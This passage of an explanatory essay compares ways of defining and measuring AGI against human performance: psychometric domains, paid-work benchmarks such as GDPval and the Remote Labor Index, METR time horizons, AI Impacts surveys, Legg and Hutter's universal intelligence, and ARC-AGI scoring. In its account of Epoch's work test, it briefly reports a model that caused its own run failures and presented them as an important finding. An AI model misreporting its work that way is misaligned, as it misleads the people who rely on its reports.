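Estimating how all of humanity would perform, rather than just a test's participants, requires a larger extrapolation still, and there is no correct answer to check it against. The models' estimates differed from one another. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the test-takers' results by an average of 17 points, and Grok 3's by 34. Some difference is expected, because three-quarters of the people in ICAR's original sample lived in the United States. But the large gap between the two models means that a question's level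 depends partly on which model made the estimate.

The reference population is also unusual because it includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this version of "human-level" may be easier for AI to meet than one based on healthy, educated people. They reply that the population only fixes the unit, much as measuring in metres does not affect which of two tables is longer. Researchers could then place students, surgeons or machines on the same scale. This is a good answer if the unit is stable, but so far the unit changes with the language model doing the estimating.

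### Whether human abilities are the right dimensions

All of these proposals except *Levels of AGI* describe machines using a fixed list of abilities that researchers drew up largely by studying people. The abilities in CHC theory come from patterns in people's test scores, and machines may have different patterns. A person who can repeat a long string of digits backwards probably reasons fairly well, because the two abilities are correlated in humans, but a simple program can reverse a million digits and do nothing else. Morris and colleagues similarly warned in 2023 that researchers must check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before using them in an AGI benchmark.

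Speed makes up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, so a company could raise a model's score by running it on faster chips. Burnell and colleagues do not count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and networks, though they would measure it separately.

Burnell and colleagues answer the wider objection by saying that their list concerns what a system can do, not how it does it. A machine can plan a journey well, for example, even if it does not plan as people do. They accept that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to performance in the real world. *A Definition of AGI* defends the human list by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. It also cites research finding that AI systems' abilities were highly correlated with the amount of computing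 used to train them. That is evidence that machines' abilities rise together, but not that they divide into the same ten parts as people's.

These replies justify using the tests to find out whether a machine can do what people do. But as with olympiad medals, a machine's score on one task may not predict its performance on another.

A second objection is that an average can hide uneven abilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors agree. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on storing memories, which would have a kind of amnesia and be much less useful than one would expect from its total score. They recommend publishing all ten scores, as do Burnell and colleagues. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that psychologists settled the list of domains beforehand, so nobody can drop the ones where a favoured model does badly.

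But every domain score is an average. GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for visual processing, with 2 points out of 4 for perception, 2 out of 3 for generating images and none for visual reasoning or scanning. A system could reach the human median for perception overall and still be unable to count the people in a photograph. Toby Walsh told Information Age in September that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". A system could score above the human median in all ten domains and still fail at such things.

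*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that covering ten domains, as the psychometric approach does, is also different from coping with new situations. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities would be hard to test. Morris and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. They argue that the remaining failures no longer matter in practice once they are rare and specialised enough.

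Abilities that no human has are harder to place on this range. Morris and colleagues put them at the Superhuman level, with examples such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. By that rule, a machine that read thoughts only slightly better than chance would be superhuman. Romero's formula gives no usable level either, because when nobody succeeds, *p* is zero and the level is infinite. With about eight billion people in the world, the highest finite level in base 10 is just under 10, for a question that exactly one person could answer.

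Burnell and colleagues note that machines can do some things people cannot, such as sensing by lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but leave such abilities to later versions of their list. Omitting them is fine for judging only whether a machine matches people, but matters more for judging what the machine could do to the world. *A Definition of AGI* addresses this by giving separate names to systems that could, for example, engineer a pandemic or run a major cyberattack, and notes that some of them could arrive before AGI.

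## Tests and forecasts based on paid work

Lists of mental faculties don't show how each faculty relates to real work. A test made of jobs avoids this problem because it uses tasks that employers already pay people to do.

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test", in a passage that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Until then, the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures their progress.

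Nilsson's employment test includes physical work, which many later definitions of AGI leave out. His lecture slides list housekeeping cleaners and roofers' helpers alongside receptionists, financial examiners and computer programmers. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as more demanding than Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot must enrol at a university and earn a degree.

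A separate program for each occupation could also pass the employment test, but Nilsson did not want researchers to build that. He argued for general-purpose, "educable" systems that would start with a limited set of built-in abilities, including learning, and that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. His measure of progress follows the specialist-in-each-job standard, while the machine he recommended is closer to the trainable-person standard. On his measure, 900 narrow programs, one for each occupation, would score 100%, while a robot that could learn any job in a year would score zero until it had learned one.

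The fraction also depends on which jobs still exist. Hardly anyone now works as a telephone switchboard operator, so a machine gets no credit for connecting calls. Automatic exchanges took over that work without imitating an operator plugging in cables. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. A machine could therefore completely change an occupation without doing the work as people used to do it.

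### Where the tasks come from

Nobody has tested a machine on all the jobs in an economy, so current tests use samples. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test, covers 44 occupations chosen using economic statistics. They are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages within each of nine sectors, which each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert several hours.

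GDPval counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its work was digital, according to a language model's classification of its tasks. Up to 40% of the work in these occupations can therefore be physical, and GDPval doesn't test that part. Registered nursing is one of the 44 occupations, but a model can do well on GDPval's nursing tasks without being able to put in a drip.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the website Upwork and bought samples of their past projects, such as animations, architectural designs and video games. After adding some work from elsewhere and removing unsuitable projects, they had 240 projects. The median project had taken its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few had taken more than 100 hours.

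Both tests leave out much paid work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes a study of many such tests, in which GDPval covered 47.8% of work activities, more than any other test. Together the tests covered 56.5%, so a model could get full marks on all of them without being tested on the other 43.5%.

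Others think the tests should be narrower. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because the most capable models are too expensive for many ordinary tasks. Their test, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and law. This selection is a sensible way to find out where a new model will be most useful, but it makes the test less representative of human jobs.

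### Who the machine competes with, and who decides

GDPval compares an AI model's work with that of the professional who wrote the task. Another expert from the same occupation sees both pieces without labels and decides which is better. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 a year ago, in December 2025.

If ties are rare, two equally good professionals would each win about half the time, so a score near 50% means a model's work is about as good as a specialist's. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to either side. The human had probably done similar work before and knew exactly what the task was meant to produce. The graders could sometimes recognise the models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so many decisions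 must have been close or a matter of taste.

A model's work can also lose to a human's and still be acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of their ratings, these experts judged the model's work better than the human's. They rated about 26% as bad and 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The remaining half or so was usable but weaker than the human's work. Nobody rated the human experts' losing work in the same way, so the study cannot show whether GPT-5 made catastrophic mistakes more often than the human experts did.

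The Remote Labor Index sets a stricter standard. At least two of three evaluators must decide that the AI's work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and that "a reasonable client" would accept it. In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The failures were often basic, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

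Over the next 13 months, the best score on the index rose from one project in 40 to about two in five. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

The percentage counts a $50 logo the same as a $10,000 design project. Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how much money each system would have earned. Manus would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, about half its score by number of projects. A comparable figure for Fable 5.2 would show whether it now completes the higher-paid projects too.

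Mazeika and colleagues call their evaluation highly reliable because evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because nearly every project had failed. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The evaluators also spent an average of 11 minutes on each project, while GDPval's graders needed about 109 minutes for each task. Now that the best model passes 41.3% of projects, far more decisions are likely to be close, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex.

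GPT-5's results from 2025 varied widely with the choice of test. It scored 57% on the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*, 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the ten domains represent a well-educated individual, whereas the remote economy is "an aggregate of diverse human specializations and skills". That may explain part of the difference, but not why GPT-5 did so much better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index, since both compare models with specialists. GDPval's tasks are usually shorter, and more of them end in a document or a spreadsheet.

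### A freelancer who took the whole test

No freelancer has attempted all 240 projects. The projects took more than 6,000 hours in total, so one person working 2,000 hours a year would need over three years to finish them, even with all the necessary skills, which few people have. If the projects were spread evenly over the 23 categories, a freelancer who could do professional work in only two categories would score about 9%.

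Fable 5.2 therefore probably outperforms every individual freelancer on this test but still fails most of the projects. It resembles the machine in the four-job example, except that it reaches the professional standard on a large minority of projects.

A second specialist might not score 100% either. The freelancer who did each project gets full marks automatically, because evaluators use that person's work as the standard. If other animators made the same video, evaluators would probably reject some of their versions. Without testing second freelancers, nobody knows whether a competent specialist would score 95% or 70% in their own field, or how far Fable 5.2 is behind that specialist.

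GDPval has the same gap. Its 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses and software developers, and each human competes only in their own.

### Measuring a task by how long people take

METR measures how long a task takes people instead of comparing finished work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then tested how AI models' success rates on the same tasks fell as the tasks got longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

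The length is always measured in human working time. A model with a one-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, but each one may take the model five minutes or several hours.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of four minutes. Kwa and colleagues put o3's at about 110 minutes and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that had continued after o3's release in April 2025, the best models would now have horizons of about 13 hours. Their actual horizons are harder to measure because METR's collection has few tasks that long. When METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to over 20 hours.

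Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's figures for an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes. Estimating its horizon at higher success rates requires an assumption about the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

METR uses a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. The odds are 4 to 1 for a 20-minute task and 1 to 1 for a 55-minute task. That increase in length is about 1.46 doublings, so each doubling divides the odds by about 2.6.

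*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler rule, in which the model is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task. Success rates then behave like a radioactive substance with a half-life of 55 minutes. If the task would take a person *t* minutes, the chance of success is

*P* = (1/2)^(*t*/55)

The two rules give these horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

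| Success rate required | Logistic curve | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 90% | 11 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 48 seconds |

The half-life rule uses only the 50% figure, yet its 80% estimate is close to METR's. The rules differ more at 99%, but under either one, a model with a horizon of almost an hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks lasting two minutes or less. These estimates are rough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI fairly well overall, but the relationship has a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes, where several of these figures fall.

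METR's chart has no equivalent horizon for people. A task's length is the time a professional takes to complete it successfully, so the chart doesn't show how often professionals fail. An expert might well give up on some of the eight-hour tasks. As with the Remote Labor Index, the human comparison is a group of specialists who each did some of the tasks and whose success is built into the measure.

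The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how difficult it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that AI struggles with some problems that people solve quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, and quickly does others that take people a very long time. A model with a horizon of several hours in software may therefore still fail at some tasks that take a person a minute. METR's original collection also included only tasks that could be marked automatically, which rules out most work that depends on a client's opinion.

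### An employer tests its own jobs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models more directly by giving them its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the planning of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

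In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee, but that Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. This error would have misled a reader who trusted the report, even if the rest of the work was good.

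Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

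Hong also compared the models with a contractor. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as the contractor did, though not as well as Epoch expects of its own staff.

The result is good evidence that current models cannot take over these jobs unsupervised, but two features of the test made it harder for them. Employees normally get comments on a draft and can revise it, whereas the models had one attempt. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch had started to automate that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes the test more useful for tracking progress, but "none" then refers only to the remaining tasks, much as switchboard operators no longer count in Nilsson's fraction.

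### Why doing the tasks may not be doing the job

A machine can do most of the work in an economy without being able to do a single job from start to finish. Suppose there are ten occupations, each made up of ten equally important tasks:

| What the machine can do | Share of tasks | Share of whole jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks in every occupation | 90% | 0% |
| Every task in nine occupations | 90% | 90% |

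The first machine would score zero on Nilsson's measure but could still put many people out of work, because an employer could give one person the remaining task from each of several jobs and dismiss the other workers. The share of whole jobs a machine can do is therefore a poor guide to how many workers an employer needs.

The tests often leave out the last task. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but they don't think even very high scores would mean AI could take over digital professions, because the tests' tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

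Working out what the task is can be a large part of a job. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. An experienced employee would often know these details already or ask a colleague, but a model taking GDPval can do neither.

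Much office work also consists of getting other people to agree. A host of the economics podcast Justified Posteriors argues that a machine that writes excellent reports would still not replace the people whose meetings the reports are for. This may be true of a senior manager, but it is less convincing for a freelancer who only delivers files. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He accepts that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many, and thinks Fable 5.2 "almost" meets the definition.

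A newer test, ORGWorld, puts models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they have to follow an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Whether 69.6% is poor by human standards depends on how often an employee would complete the same day without breaking a rule.

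For anyone who prefers the trainable-person standard, the biggest omission from GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's work test is learning on the job. They measure something closer to a worker's first day than to performance after months of practice. Epoch has a separate test of learning, in which models play a complicated board game repeatedly. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that the models improved with experience. The result predates the current models and concerns one game, but it bears directly on whether a system is "educable" in Nilsson's sense.

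Somebody also has to take responsibility for the result, and this has a cost that can be calculated. GPT-5 produced its GDPval work about 90 times faster than the experts, who took an average of 404 minutes per task. But an expert needed about 109 minutes to check the model's work. If the expert lets GPT-5 try once, checks the result and redoes the task in the 61% of cases where the model falls short, the average time in minutes is

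4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360

That saves only 11%. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the same procedure takes about 464 minutes, so the expert would have been quicker working alone. A model has to succeed at least 27% of the time to make up for the time spent checking. An employer who skipped the check would save nearly all the time but would have to accept the occasional catastrophic mistake, which Patwardhan and colleagues did not include in their calculation.

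### "Every task" and "all occupations"

The difference between tasks and jobs has a surprisingly large effect on forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts carried out in 2023, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked about two milestones:

- **High-level machine intelligence:** unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
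- **Full automation of labour:** for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

For both questions, respondents had to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being allowed on a jury, and consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The question about occupations had 774 respondents.

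The order of these dates makes little sense. A machine that can do every task can do all the tasks in every occupation, so full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet researchers put it 69 years later, and earlier surveys had found a similar gap:

| Survey | 50% chance of "every task" | 50% chance of "all occupations" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
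| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 results come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which had 352 respondents. The forecast dates are now outdated, because none of the respondents had seen the models that do paid freelance work today. The dates were also unstable, and the one for all occupations moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The gap between the dates for all tasks and all occupations is more informative, because it appeared in all three surveys.

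One likely reason is that "occupation" brings to mind things that "task" does not, such as dealing with a frightened patient or noticing a colleague's mistake. The order of the questions may also have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first probably leads people to give a later date. The surveys can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of these extra questions.

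Neither milestone requires a general machine. A different machine for each task or occupation would satisfy both definitions, just as 900 narrow programs would pass Nilsson's test. People who cite the 2047 date as a forecast of AGI are therefore adding a requirement of generality that was not in the survey.

The forecast date for AGI also depends on whether the definition requires machines to do every paid task or nearly every one. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks that humans are paid to do machines could handle. The median answer was 21.5% at the time and 60% within ten years. The median forecast was a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. By these estimates, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as going from 21.5% to 90%. The definition in OpenAI's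 charter requires only "most" economically valuable work, so it could be met decades before a definition that requires all of it.

A survey from 2012 and 2013 by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used another wording, in which a machine had to carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) repeated the survey with more people, partly because only 29 of the original 170 respondents were among the most cited researchers in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. Even with a larger sample, the wording doesn't specify whether the machine has to match a typical surgeon or a typical person attempting surgery.

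## Alternatives to human performance as the standard

Every human benchmark depends on which humans someone chooses, so some researchers have looked for a standard that doesn't require that choice. They have tried formulas that cover all possible tasks, measures of how quickly a system learns, and requirements set by the task itself, such as producing a proof that a computer can check. These standards remove people from part of the comparison, but most still depend on them in another part.

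### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person at a keyboard. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right.

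Their formula adds up the agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- **π** is the agent, and **Υ(π)** is its universal intelligence.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. **μ** is one of them.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
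- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

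Suppose there were only three environments. One rewards the agent for always pressing the same button, one for alternating between two buttons, and one for winning at chess. Say the shortest programs that simulate them are 2, 3 and 6 bits long, although real ones would be much longer.

| Environment | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
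| Alternating buttons | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 1/64 | 1 | 0 |

The chess program scores 1/64, or about 0.016. The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8, or 0.325, which is about 20 times as much, even though it never wins at chess. Legg and Hutter likewise give Deep Blue a very low score because it can only play chess.

A person would get a score like any other agent. Legg and Hutter suspect that this score might not be very high compared with those of some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for processing signals from human senses. The formula therefore avoids using human performance as the standard, but it is of little use for questions about jobs. If describing an operating theatre took a million bits, surgery would have a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), and learning to perform it would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

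### Why the score cannot be calculated

No computer can work out K for every environment. To show that a program is the shortest, one has to rule out every shorter program. Some of these may run for a very long time without producing an answer, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop.

Legg and Hutter accept this and argue that a definition doesn't also have to serve as a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can only check for some patterns. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical version, but any such test can cover only a finite sample of environments.

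The score also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language in which program length is measured. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the old machine and the new one. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million, although the same difference would hardly matter when describing a very long string.

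If another machine had the rules of chess built in, chess might take 1 bit, the same-button game 5 bits and the alternating game 6. The chess program would then score 0.5 and the learner about 0.04, reversing the ranking.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the problem can be much worse. It describes an environment in which one opening action earns the maximum reward for ever and another earns nothing for ever. If the weighting gives this environment 99.9% of the total, every agent that starts with the good action scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with the bad one scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

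A more elaborate construction takes any strategy that a computer can follow and uses an environment that stops all rewards as soon as the agent departs from that strategy. If this environment has a short enough program on a given machine, the strategy scores almost as well on that machine as any agent could, even if the strategy is to do nothing.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. In any ordinary programming language, the two button games have much shorter programs than chess. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine. One could require short translations to and from an approved machine, but someone would then have to choose that machine.

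*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. Without Occam's razor, the weights would need another justification.

### Generality relative to chosen tasks

*The Relativity of AGI*, published in January 2026, dismisses "human-level intelligence" as "a sociological comparison", because people differ so much and nobody has agreed on the tasks. It argues that calling a system general has no meaning until one specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and how much time, computing power and other resources the system may use. The system's generality is then its average score on the tasks, weighted by how often each comes up.

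In the four-job example, whether the machine or the surgeon has the higher average depends on how common each job is. When the jobs are equally common, the machine averages 60 and the surgeon 37.5, but the surgeon's average is higher once surgery makes up more than about 57% of the tasks.

A stricter version replaces the average with the level that a system reaches on nearly all the tasks. If the four jobs are equally common and the system is allowed to fall below that level on 10% of tasks, the machine's level is 60 and the surgeon's is 20.

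The paper also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. Suppose AGI requires success on 99% of tasks, and a system fails only at reading handwriting. It qualifies if handwriting makes up 0.9% of the tasks but not if it makes up 1.1%. This is a minor concern, because any pass mark has the same effect on systems close to it. If 0.2% of the tasks change, a system's success rate can change by at most 0.2 percentage points, so a system well above the mark will still pass.

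The approach needs no human scores, and it is much easier to apply than universal intelligence because researchers can draw a sample of tasks and mark the results. But it does not specify which tasks to use, and anyone interested in employment would probably choose human jobs.

### Learning efficiently

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Roughly,

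efficiency = skill gained × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is greater when the test differs more from anything the system has practised.

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after five million. The first learns far more efficiently. Its lead would be smaller if its designers had built in strategies from similar games, because it would have started with more knowledge. Chollet's full formula measures prior knowledge and experience by the length of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

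The definition doesn't mention people, but Chollet wants to measure progress specifically against human intelligence. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This adds an explicit efficiency requirement to the trainable-person standard.

### What a panel solved and what a person solved

Chollet's tests of this ability, the ARC-AGI series, began in 2019 with puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of short video games. They come without instructions, so players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal.

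ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, but this claim is about panels of people, not individuals. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For ARC-AGI-3, about ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them had finished.

Individuals did much less well:

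| Test | What the panel solved | How individuals did |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation puzzles | 99%, each by at least one of ten people | 64% on average |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | 100%, each by at least two people | 53% or less on average |
| ARC-AGI-3, 25 public games | 100%, each by at least two people | Finished the game in 42% of attempts |

The figures in the first two rows come from a LessWrong post, *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Its estimate for ARC-AGI-2 is based on a chart showing that, on average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. The 42% comes from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports 145 successes in 342 attempts. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. ARC Prize considers the private games, which it uses for official scores,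 significantly harder.

*H-ARC* (2024), a study of the original puzzles, found that panels solved nearly all of them and treats this as evidence that human intelligence can in principle solve any such puzzle. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that any one person can solve them all. A panel can solve every puzzle even if each member fails half of them, just as a workforce can do both surgery and wiring.

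Checking puzzles this way also lets some very hard ones through. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, there is a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will. The LessWrong post makes this point in general terms and adds that the testers had an incentive to give up on difficult puzzles, because they earned $5 for each success within a 90-minute session. Their scores may therefore understate what they could have done with more time. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 407 people solved 62% of the items they attempted, but many of those items are not in the final test.

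### How people set the scale in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions, such as pressing a key or clicking a square. For each level of a game, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scoring rule:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (*h*/*a*)²

where *h* is the human median and *a* is the number of actions the machine took. If the human median is 20 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. No level can score more than 115%, and an unfinished level scores zero.

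Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level is worth five times as much as the first. A game's total cannot exceed 100%, and it is below 100% if the machine leaves any level unfinished.

A machine can make up for a slow performance on one level with a fast one on another. If it scores 115% on the first four levels and takes 10% more actions than the human median on the last, its weighted average is 104%, which counts as 100%. ARC Prize therefore slightly overstates what a score of 100% means when it says that the machine at least matched the human median on every level.

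"Median human" also needs qualifying, because the median for each level includes only people who completed it. On a hard level, the machine is compared with the few who did.

Until April 2026, ARC Prize used the second-best player for comparison. It changed this because one lucky choice could give a player an unusually low count. ARC Prize says its scoring changes that month raised scores by about half a percentage point. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out that ARC Prize released new versions of 15 games at the same time, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

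A score based on the number of actions does not account for how long a model reasons between moves or how much it read in training. To reduce the advantage of prior knowledge, the games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

Training can still help a model score well. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reports that a Gemini 3 model used the test's standard number codes for colours while solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although its instructions had not mentioned them. ARC Prize concluded that the training data had probably included a lot of ARC material. By Chollet's definition, this training should count as experience and lower the model's efficiency, but a score based only on actions in the game cannot account for it.

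Whether an AI system or a person appears more efficient can depend on which resource is measured. GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than people in actions, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

*Witness* (2026), another puzzle test, also scores machines against the smallest number of actions that could solve each level. This standard doesn't depend on human performance. But it counts only the moves needed by a player who already knows the rules, and even an excellent learner would usually need extra moves to discover them.

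### Scores and test setups

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That run used the adapted setup. In the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

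The setups differ mainly in how the model keeps track of what it has done. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features the developer built for the model.

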